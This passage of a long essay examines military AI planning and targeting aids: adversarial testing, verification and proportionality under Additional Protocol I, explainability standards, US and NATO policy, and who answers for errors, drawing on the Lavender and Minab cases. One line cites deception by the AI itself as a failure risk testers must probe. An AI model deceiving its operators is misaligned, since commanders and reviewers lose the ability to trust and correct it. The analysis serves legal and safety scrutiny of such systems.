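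The testers should attack the staff's planning as hard as they attack the system. Suppose skilled officers spend two months looking for enemy tactics that defeat each method. The system's success rate falls from 71 percent to 45, and the staff's falls from 58 percent to 50. The system would then be the better choice against an enemy who knew little about it and the worse choice against one who had studied it. Both lower figures might still be too high, since a cleverer attacker could find something the testers missed. A test report should state how long the attackers worked and whether they had a copy of the system, because failing to find a weakness in an afternoon is little evidence that none exists.

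An army can also make its choices harder to predict. If two plans are almost equally good, it can choose between them at random, so that an enemy who has studied the system still has to prepare for both. This works poorly when one plan is much better than the other, and it would be irresponsible if the worse plan put many more civilians in danger.

Retesting is necessary because the conditions, the enemy and the software all change. Kapusta and colleagues list worn sensors, changing input data and systems that keep learning after delivery among the causes. A fixed schedule alone is a poor guide to when to retest, because a new type of jammer, the first snow or a software update may matter more than the passing of a year. An update can change answers that used to be right. An army could suspend its approval of a system after any such event until a short set of tests shows that performance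 holds.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a system might resist attackers better if it changed while they were still learning to exploit it, but every change also produces a version that nobody has tested. An army that updates its planner weekly and tests it yearly would be relying on test results from a version it no longer uses. Waiting for a full trial before each update gives the enemy months to learn to exploit the same version. A compromise is to run every new version overnight through a large set of past battles and known deceptions, and reserve the expensive exercises with real brigades for major changes.

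## What the law of war requires of the person who decides

Testing can show the colonel how far to trust her system, but whether she may lawfully act on a recommendation also depends on what it recommends. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the strictest of them apply only to attacks. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Moving fuel, marching to a river and choosing a bridge are not attacks, so the rules on attacks do not require a commander to have reasons for these decisions, let alone to know why a computer recommended them.

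So if the system ranks the centre first, these rules leave the colonel free to take her brigade that way based on the system's track record alone. The rules apply when her guns fire on the artillery position on the high ground above the road, because shelling it is an attack. One recommended plan may contain dozens of attacks among hundreds of orders that the rules on attacks don't cover.

Article 57 also imposes a wider duty of "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which lawyers generally take to include troop movements. The colonel therefore has to consider the villagers before she sends several hundred vehicles past their houses. She can do that by finding out who is still there and keeping the heaviest vehicles off the main street, without knowing how the software factored the village into its recommendation.

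More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding, still applies to them. Kwik and Van Engers (2021) point out in *Algorithmic fog of war*, a study of opaque AI in weapons, that much of the law of war is customary.

### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander's decision by what she could have known when she made it. The classic case involves Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated across northern Norway in late 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so he had his men evacuate the population and burn the houses. The pursuit never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, though it convicted him on others. The judges thought he might well have been wrong about the military need but could honestly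 have believed in it, given how things looked to him at the time.

Later judges have required more than honesty, which anyone who follows a computer could easily show. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, if that person made reasonable use of the available information. Similarly, they held that an attacker may not target someone when it isn't reasonable, on the information he has, to believe that the person is a combatant.

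This test doesn't demand perfect software. Kwik and Van Engers note that no weapon has ever been accurate all the time, and that the law does not penalise people who make reasonable mistakes while acting rationally and in good faith. But a system's test record is part of the information available to its user. An officer who knows that a classifier fails in snow, and orders a strike in a snowstorm based only on its output, can't use an honest belief in that output as a defence. The same reasoning can count against an officer who ignores a system. If the colonel's classifier had recognised ambulances far more reliably than her analysts in conditions like today's, and it labelled a vehicle an ambulance, she would need a good reason to shell the vehicle anyway.

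London's argument therefore has some support in the law, because relying on a well-tested method can be a reasonable use of information. How much the method's record can justify depends on which rule the commander must satisfy.

### Identifying a lawful target

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it said it understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military ones.

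Whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher is a question of fact, so a classifier's test record is relevant evidence for anyone who has to verify a target. A ship's crew with ten seconds before a suspected missile arrives can't send a drone to look at it. The test record may be nearly all the evidence they have, and a very good one may be enough. But an officer who has been watching a suspected weapons store for a week can fly a drone over it, ask a second source or wait another day. Because she must do everything feasible to verify the target, the classifier's record doesn't excuse her from a check she has time to make.

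The colonel can make this check without an explanation of the software. Suppose her system labels a barn an enemy command post without giving any reason. A drone then shows aerials on the roof, a generator and officers arriving in staff cars. She has good grounds of her own for thinking the barn is a military target, and how the system picked it out hardly matters for verification.

Scott Sullivan, who teaches at West Point, defends a stricter view in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He argues that a commander will find it difficult to verify a target if she doesn't know what information led the system to recommend it, or how the system weighed that information. His argument is most persuasive when the information exists only inside the system. Suppose software flags a man as a fighter because of a pattern in several thousand phone records. Drone footage of him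 at home with his family wouldn't show whether he is a fighter. The officer then has to examine the grounds for the flag, find other evidence or rely on the system's track record.

Some classifications also involve a legal judgment. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but international law does not define direct participation, according to a US naval handbook that Sullivan cites. If two lawyers disagree about a farmer who stores ammunition for the enemy, a system trained on one lawyer's labels will sometimes be wrong by the other's, so its measured accuracy would depend partly on who labelled the test cases.

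Article 50 adds that an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt. The United Kingdom holds that the rule applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption, but since 2023 it has directed commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. None of these texts gives a percentage, so an officer who sees "91 percent" beside a name can't look up whether that is enough. The figure may also overstate the system's accuracy, as happened when the US Air Force's experimental program reported 90 percent confidence but was right about a quarter of the time.

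### Lavender and the average error

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. After that, the sources said, officers often spent around 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male.

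The Israeli army denied this, stating that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that it meets the legal definitions. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or the sample, so the figures remain allegations, but they are still useful for working out what an average error rate can justify.

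If the system was wrong about 10 percent of 37,000 people, it marked about 3,700 by mistake. That alone doesn't prove a breach of the law, which tolerates reasonable mistakes, and analysts working without software might have made as many. But an average doesn't show which cases are doubtful. The 10 percent could combine an error rate of 2 percent for 29,600 people with one of 42 percent for the other 7,400. An officer who knew that a man belonged to the smaller group would have good reason to doubt that he was a fighter. The presumption in Article 50 protects each person separately, so strong evidence against his neighbour doesn't make up for weak evidence against him.

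The person deciding must also compare the error rate with what a further check would achieve. If half an hour's work on each name would reveal four out of five mistakes, checking 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or 18.5 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day, and would spare about 2,960 people. An army about to be overrun might not have the analysts or the time, but an army choosing when to bomb people in their homes would struggle to argue that the check wasn't feasible. A 20-second look that only establishes a target's sex would catch women marked by mistake, but it is no evidence that a man is a fighter.

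A system with an error rate of 0.1 percent would change this, because it would make about 37 mistakes among the 37,000. That may be less doubt than soldiers have always had to accept. If the testers had checked the error rate on people like those the army was about to attack, tested accuracy could satisfy most of the verification requirement. It can't do so when the error rate is 10 percent and there is time to check.

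### Judging whether harm is excessive

Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if its expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". To apply this rule, a commander has to estimate both the harm and the advantage, then judge whether the harm is excessive.

Testers can check the first estimate. A program might predict how many people will be in a building at a given hour and how many a particular bomb would kill. If somebody counts the dead after enough strikes, the army can find out whether the predictions tend to be too low. Estimating the military advantage also involves forecasts, for example that destroying a fuel depot will delay the enemy by six hours. But the value of that delay depends on the rest of the campaign. It might save the colonel's brigade on the night of the crossing and make no difference a week later.

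Testers cannot score the final judgment because it has no agreed answer. Even if the strike on the depot kills three civilians and delays the enemy by six hours, exactly as the system predicted, no investigation would reveal whether three deaths were excessive. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor thought it unlikely that a human-rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian deaths against military advantage in the same way, and said that commanders with different backgrounds might also disagree in close cases. In an experiment that Daniel Statman and colleagues published in 2020, officers and academic experts judged the same hypothetical attacks and gave widely varying answers.

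An army could ask 100 officers to judge each of 1,000 past strikes and train a system to match the majority. A score of 95 percent would then measure the system's agreement with those officers. If they had split 60 to 40 on a strike, siding with the 60 wouldn't make the system right in the way that correctly identifying a tank would.

Mathematically, a program that recommends attacks has to put a price on a life somewhere. It might calculate

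advantage − w × expected civilian deaths

and approve the attack if the result is above zero. An attack with an advantage of 10 points and four expected deaths passes if w is 2 (10 − 8 = 2) and fails if w is 3 (10 − 12 = −2). No experiment can measure the correct value of w. In the colonel's system it is effectively zero, because her simulator counted only missions achieved.

Testing can still catch gross errors, because nearly everyone agrees on some cases. Killing 200 people to destroy one empty lorry would be excessive on any serious view, so testers can check whether a system recommends such a strike. Close cases remain a matter of judgment.

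The commander can make that judgment without following the network's calculations if the system gives her separate estimates of the expected harm and the military advantage. If it reports that a strike would probably kill between two and five people and delay the enemy by six hours, and both kinds of estimate have a good record, she can weigh one against the other. She can't do this if it reports only that the strike is "proportionate", because she doesn't know what she is being asked to accept. Sullivan's fear that commanders will lose control over proportionality is well founded for a system that reports only that conclusion. The remedy is to have the system report the estimates separately, which is much easier than explaining a neural network.

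### The argument about numbers

Some legal scholars object even to separate estimates, because they worry about how numbers affect the people who use them. The United States used to set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a higher authority's approval. The figure was reportedly 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, has explained that the military used the values to determine who had to approve a strike and never meant them to define what was lawful. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018.

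The critics reply that such a limit becomes an anchor, a first number that pulls later judgments towards it. If the limit is 20, a strike expected to kill 12 people looks acceptable, even though 12 deaths may be far too many for a minor target. The critics expect software to make this worse, because it produces such numbers quickly and makes them look precise, and because officers who keep accepting its output may lose the skill to question it.

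They also think the numbers lead staffs to skip a step. The law requires precautions first, and only harm that nobody could feasibly avoid should be weighed against the military advantage. Say a strike on a headquarters at noon would kill eight office cleaners, and the same strike at midnight would kill nobody. A program that compares each strike's expected civilian deaths with a limit of 20 will approve both. If the army can wait until midnight without losing the advantage, the noon strike is unlawful, however important the headquarters is.

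*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* takes a more favourable view, arguing that AI is likely to make some of the vaguer elements of targeting law more objective. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that commanders already estimate civilian harm systematically, which has led some scholars to suggest that operators could set limits in advance for particular kinds of target. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outline a hypothetical targeting system that combines learned and hand-written knowledge, with the law built into its design from the start.

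The critics are right that no figure can settle what is excessive, but that isn't a good reason to keep the figures from commanders. A commander who knows that the likely number of civilians nearby is eight can probably protect them better than one who has only a vague impression that "some civilians" may be there. The noon strike goes wrong because the program compares the deaths with a limit when it should compare the strike with the alternatives. A program that showed the expected deaths for every hour of the day would help the commander take the precaution.

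### Reviewing a system before its users receive it

Article 36 requires states to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Tested accuracy matters most in this review, because the reviewers are judging a type of equipment rather than a particular attack. Kwik and Van Engers give the Orkan, a rocket that Serb forces fired at Zagreb, as an example of a weapon too inaccurate to be lawful. The Yugoslavia tribunal regarded it as indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets in the city.

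Whether equipment is lawful can depend on where it is used. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation to military lawyers, Kwik (2026) asks whether an AI system that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is unlawful even if the army uses it in a desert. A reviewer can therefore approve a system with restrictions on its use, as London proposes for medical AI.

Lawyers can dispute whether a planning tool counts as a means or method of warfare. William Boothby, a retired senior Royal Air Force lawyer, discusses autonomous weapons and decision-support systems together in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He thinks commanders may assume that whatever their state issues to them is lawful to use within the limits set out in the review and the instructions. This assumption would help a commander a great deal, but it covers the tool and not everything she does with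 it. Soldiers may likewise assume that their rifles are lawful, but they must still check whom they are shooting at.

The assumption is only as reliable as the review. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that could make a system perform badly, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI itself, and to test for all of them. Kapusta and colleagues admit that nobody can test a neural network exhaustively, so a complex system probably couldn't meet that standard. Boothby's more workable proposal is to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. States would set a minimum level for each use of AI. A decision to use nuclear weapons, for example, would require a perfect score, while a tool for sorting intelligence reports might need much less.

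### How opaque is too opaque?

No treaty specifically prohibits black boxes, but Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a state arguably cannot use fully opaque AI weapons and still meet all its obligations. They reason from foreseeability, and argue that opacity makes several duties harder to fulfil. Reviewers have to be confident that a weapon will work outside the laboratory, and commanders have to anticipate what it will do in a particular place against a particular enemy. If something goes wrong, the state has to find the cause, both to prevent a repetition and to help establish who is to blame.

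The paper covers only physical weapons, not digital tools that support decisions, so its analysis applies to the colonel's system only by analogy. It also sets a lower standard for commanders than its conclusion might suggest. It argues that it would probably be unreasonable to expect anyone to interpret an algorithm in the field, when lives are at stake. A commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the system will behave in her situation. Engineers should make the system interpretable during development, when they can find its weaknesses and pass them on as instructions. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. An important cause was that too little effort had gone into finding the system's weaknesses during design, so its operators didn't know about them.

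This is a strong argument for knowing when a system fails but a weaker one for knowing how it works, which Wood thinks a soldier doesn't need to know. Kwik and Van Engers themselves cite the view that understanding how inputs relate to outputs would probably be enough for informed decisions. London could accept most of that. The disagreement is about failures that testing has missed, because an engineer who can inspect a system's workings may find some of them before an enemy does.

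Boothby asks whether success in tests is enough to justify using a system, when it may have given acceptable answers for the wrong reasons and the same logic may later produce a disastrous one. The pneumonia model, which gave asthmatics misleadingly low risk scores, shows that this can happen. Boothby gives no general answer and leaves the question to judgment about the particular system and its use. He expects that states fighting for survival will use whatever gives them a large advantage, whether or not it has been explained.

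Kwik and Van Engers argue in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023) that the law of war sets minimums for performance and explainability, and that once a system meets both, performance should come first. According to the Asser Institute (2024), a research centre for international law in The Hague, this guideline is meant for cases where a simpler model would be easier to explain but less accurate.

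In a hypothetical application of the guideline, an army is choosing among four classifiers, and its engineers have scored how well users can understand each one.

| Classifier | Correct identifications | Explainability (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 0 |
| B | 94% | 2 |
| C | 90% | 4 |
| D | 78% | 5 |

If the minimums are 85 percent for accuracy and 2 points for explainability, the army should buy B, the more accurate of the two systems that meet both. If the explainability minimum is 3, it should buy C, and if it is zero, A. The choice depends entirely on that minimum, which the guideline doesn't provide because it is qualitative. London would presumably set the minimum at zero unless someone showed that a higher one protected people. An army that chose C over A would be accepting seven more wrong identifications in every 100, so it should be able to show what civilians gain in return.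 The gain might be errors that users catch because they understand the system, which an army can count in a trial.

Sullivan fears that the trend is in the opposite direction. He argues that the rush to adopt systems that neither designers nor operators understand will inevitably lead to catastrophe. He bases his case on the wording of the rules and the nature of neural networks, and doesn't cite an attack that an explanation would have prevented. Good evidence of that kind would be hard to get while most strike records stay secret.

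### What governments have adopted

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Salmanowitz observed that the earlier version didn't make clear how much human influence was appropriate, and the Pentagon kept the phrase in the revision. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but a weapon could have one even if nobody could understand its neural network. Since the directive is about weapons, it doesn't cover a planning tool like the colonel's, which has no part in releasing or guiding them.

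That text may already be out of date. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in national security. Under the heading of assurance, it calls for AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and safe from unauthorised interference, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The list doesn't include explainability. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

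The Pentagon had already approved a revised targeting doctrine in April. It anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another Bloomberg story. In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions. The doctrine acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Having a human in the loop wouldn't by itself satisfy Article 57, because a person who has no time to check anything hasn't done everything feasible to verify the target.

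NATO and the United Kingdom have gone further on paper. NATO's 2021 strategy made "explainability and traceability" one of its six principles for responsible AI use and called for applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. Sullivan notes that the 2024 revision recommitted the alliance to these principles but set no goals for achieving explainability. The British defence ministry's principles, published in 2022, require that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers include ways to make this possible. In both documents, "appropriately" is loose enough that a commander who knows a system's task, limits and record could claim to understand it appropriately without knowing how it reached any particular output.

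States have been discussing binding rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus. The latest drafts touch on the opacity of AI. At informal talks before the first formal session of 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed the expert group's draft report in August as a reflection of growing agreement but wanted several critical elements added.

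The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Any one of the 128 parties can block an agreement, so the rules will probably suit the least willing parties, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

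The Red Cross is asking for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. The negotiators' mandate doesn't cover decision-support systems, so even if the Red Cross got both bans, the colonel would still have to work from the rules of 1977.

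## Who answers when a followed recommendation goes wrong

Suppose the colonel takes the centre, and enemy artillery starts hitting her column. Her targeting software labels a barn near the village as the post directing the guns. Fog has grounded her drones, and her analysts can't agree on what the barn is. In tests in fog, the software's labels of this kind were right 95% of the time, and analysts' labels 80% of the time. She orders her artillery to shell the barn, which kills all twelve villagers sheltering inside.

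"Who is responsible for those deaths?" could mean any of four questions, whose answers can differ: did the colonel fail to control her troops, was her order a crime, should she keep her command, or what does her country owe the families?

### Four kinds of responsibility

Command responsibility is a superior's legal liability for her subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), applies to a commander who knew or should have known that forces under her effective control were committing or about to commit crimes. She is liable if she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or report them for prosecution. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had killed, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018,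 largely because they thought the trial judges had misjudged what he could have done from another country to stop his troops.

The barn case differs because the colonel ordered the shelling herself. A prosecutor would rely on Article 25, which covers people who commit or order a crime, and would have to prove what she intended and knew.

Soldiers usually mean something broader by command responsibility. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, and a commander can lose her post without breaking any law. In the summer of 2017, two American destroyers collided with merchant ships and 17 sailors died. The Navy dismissed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, who was aboard neither ship.

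A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. No court convicted anyone, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

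### Why software is not a subordinate

Article 28 doesn't apply to the colonel as the software's superior, even though armies like to describe AI systems as members of a team. The article depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. The ICC tries only human beings, and a crime requires a state of mind that a classifier doesn't have. The measures in the article don't suit software either, because the colonel can switch the program off or report a fault but can't refer it for prosecution.

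Article 28 still covers the people who use the software. If one of her battery commanders knowingly shells ambulances because the program ranked them highly, and she should have known, she may be liable for his crime. But if he honestly believed the program's label, he has probably committed no crime, so there was none for her to prevent. The words "should have known" therefore mostly don't cover careless reliance on a machine.

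Other rules can cover part of that gap. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty even when it results from neglect. An officer who ignored a printed warning that the classifier fails in fog could face that charge without proof that she meant to hit civilians.

### Good faith and the guilty mind

Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if she acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, she must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The relevant war crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and the colonel meant to hit a fire-control post. A mistake of fact is a defence under Article 32 if it negates the required mental element, as hers does. An attack can therefore break the rules on precautions without being a crime the ICC could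 punish.

Courts disagree about whether knowingly taking a risk is enough for criminal liability. The judges who convicted Galić for the siege of Sarajevo held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", but that mere carelessness isn't enough. ICC judges took a narrower view in 2009, in an early decision in Bemba's case, holding that recklessness does not satisfy Article 30 and that the accused must have been virtually certain of the result.

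The software's record matters on either view. If its labels are right 95 percent of the time in fog, a colonel who relies on one can credibly claim that she believed it. If she knew they were right only 40 percent of the time in fog, a court that followed the Galić judges could convict her for going ahead. On the narrower view she might still be acquitted, since a 60 percent chance of error is well short of virtual certainty.

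The problem is harder when there are many strikes. If an army shells 1,000 buildings because of such labels, about 50 of the labels will be wrong. Since it is almost certain that some will be, the army arguably knows it will hit civilians, but a prosecutor has to prove what the accused knew about a particular attack, and each attack looked 95 percent likely to be lawful. If the army relied on its analysts instead, it could expect about 200 mistakes, and few people would conclude that it intended to attack 200 civilian buildings. The officials who approved the software for all 1,000 strikes accepted the 50 mistakes in advance, so they should have to show that they looked for a better method.

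### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in 2004:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about its behaviour and has enough control over it.
2. With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets this condition. The maker answers for a faulty design, and the operator answers for using the machine against the instructions.
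3. A machine that learns may go on changing its rules in use, so its makers can't predict what it will do and its operators can't fully control it.
4. Some of the harm it causes is therefore harm for which nobody meets the condition.

Matthias concluded that societies would have to give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

In 2007 Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the reply to London about interpretable medical AI, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He added a premise from the ethics of war, that an army fights justly only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes. He considered three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and the more it chooses for itself, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The officer who launched it did not pick the target. The weapon can't suffer, so punishing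 it would be pointless. He thought none of them could justly take the blame, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow was writing about a weapon that picks its own targets. The colonel picked the barn herself, so she had the control that Sparrow's officer lacked. A smaller version of the problem remains, because Matthias's first step requires knowledge as well as control, and she couldn't tell how this barn differed from those the software had labelled correctly.

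The best reply is that the colonel knew what risk she was taking. Officers already answer for such risks. If 2 percent of a batch of shells fall short, nobody can say which ones will, but an officer who fires them over a village answers for having used that batch there. Similarly, the colonel answers for relying on the software, including whether its record covered barns in fog, whether she had time for another check, and whether silencing the guns was worth a 5 percent chance of hitting the wrong building. She can discuss all of that without knowing how the network works.

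This reply assumes that she had a real choice. Witnesses at the congressional hearing Oliverio covered on 16 September 2026 gave some reason to doubt that. Their testimony was a general warning, so it doesn't settle how much control anyone had over a particular strike. But if they are right, an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day may take the blame for decisions she barely influenced. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect what is behind it.

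So institutions also have to answer for what they control. If the testers measured the 95 percent in clear weather and the manual omits this, the fault may lie with the testers rather than the colonel. Whoever sets the pace of decisions also has to answer for it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army can't create time pressure by adopting a faster method and then use that pressure to excuse the precautions it skipped. The briefing also warns that the design of these systems, the contracts for them and the role of private companies make accountability harder.

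Spreading responsibility this widely may leave each of twenty people with a share too small for anyone to act on. An army can reduce this problem by naming beforehand the officer who signs for the test report, for the limits on use and for the decision to issue the system.

Sometimes everyone will have done their job well and the barn will be one of the 5 in 100. Nobody is then to blame, but that can happen with a careful human staff too, and the state can still compensate the families.

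### The school at Minab

The Minab strike shows how many people can share in one error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to more than 170, most of them children.

A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported on 17 September. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The mission thought the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target was reckless, not merely negligent, because the United States had been aware of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

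Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission's findings are not legally binding and that the US State Department rejects them. Recklessness might also not be enough for a conviction under the ICC's narrower reading of Article 30. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, so the ICC could probably hear the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction.

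Most of what is publicly known about AI's role comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), they describe small failures that added up, including outdated intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and overreliance on AI. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) adds that an analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

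Some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site.

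EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. The New Indian Express notes that nobody has yet shown that AI chose the school on its own. Even if Maven did recommend the site, the database already listed it as military, so the original mistake may not have been Maven's.

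If the officials' account is right, someone could have found the mistake at Minab by comparing two databases or looking at a recent photograph, without any explanation of a neural network. The staff erred by relying on a system to spot stale intelligence, which its maker says was not its responsibility. London's rule that users should confine a system to the tasks on which testers have shown it to be accurate would have applied directly.

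The public still can't check that account. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for several months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, and O'Connor noted that the findings were still unreleased in late November. So far, secrecy has kept the families from getting an answer at least as effectively as an opaque algorithm could.

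### What a court, a superior and a family are owed

If the colonel tells a court that the software was right more often than her staff, that is relevant evidence of good faith. The court will also want to know whether it was right more often in fog and on buildings like this one, and what else she knew. If a neighbour had phoned to say that families were in the barn, the 95 percent figure would no longer apply.

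A mechanistic explanation would rarely help the court judge the colonel. If engineers discover a year later that the network reacted to the shape of the barn's roof, that can't change what she knew that night. The explanation could matter a great deal in a case against a developer who had known that the network reacted to roofs and hadn't disclosed it, or if the colonel claimed that the enemy had tampered with the software.

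A commander who follows a recommendation that goes wrong owes her superior a fuller explanation than she owes a court, because he has to decide whether to leave her in command and keep the software in use. Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, points out that officers must justify decisions in war to their commanders, political leaders, the public and history. He worries that they can't do this if they don't know why a system reached its conclusion.

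But she can justify relying on the software without explaining its output. She could tell her superior that the guns were killing her engineers, that no drone could fly, that the software had done better than analysts in fog, and why she had rejected using smoke or halting. He should not be satisfied if she says only that the software was usually right, since that would be equally true of a strike she had never thought about. He may need to know how the software produced its recommendation to decide whether other brigades should stop using it, and he should ask the software's engineers for that explanation.

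The families may find the colonel's answer close to an insult. A patient who accepts an unexplained diagnosis usually agreed to the test, but the villagers agreed to nothing. The answer still has some value to them, because an army that used the less accurate method would probably have hit more barns with families inside. But it defends a policy, and they are asking about twelve people. They are owed an admission of what happened, an honest inquiry into whether anyone did wrong, and compensation if the attack was unlawful, though a decent state would pay even if it was lawful.

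A description of the network's internal weights would give them none of this. If the software had mistaken the heat from a stove for that of a military generator, telling them so plainly might help a little.

A recent case that did not involve AI suggests that even a long explanation can leave families dissatisfied. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American reservists at a port in Kuwait. In mid-November the US Army briefed at least three of the families on a report of nearly 400 pages. After about three hours, one relative wished the briefing had given her "more than what I had yesterday", according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. Another said it grew tense when relatives pressed the Army on why the unit had moved. Several relatives thought there was too little accountability. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No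 Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* explains that the inquiry examined the facts of the attack, and that looking for misconduct would have required a different kind of inquiry.

A few American families can't represent villagers bombed by a foreign army. But these relatives wanted the reasons for a human decision and someone to answer for it. A commander who followed a black box can provide both if she tells them truthfully why she relied on it.

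### Learning from the mistake

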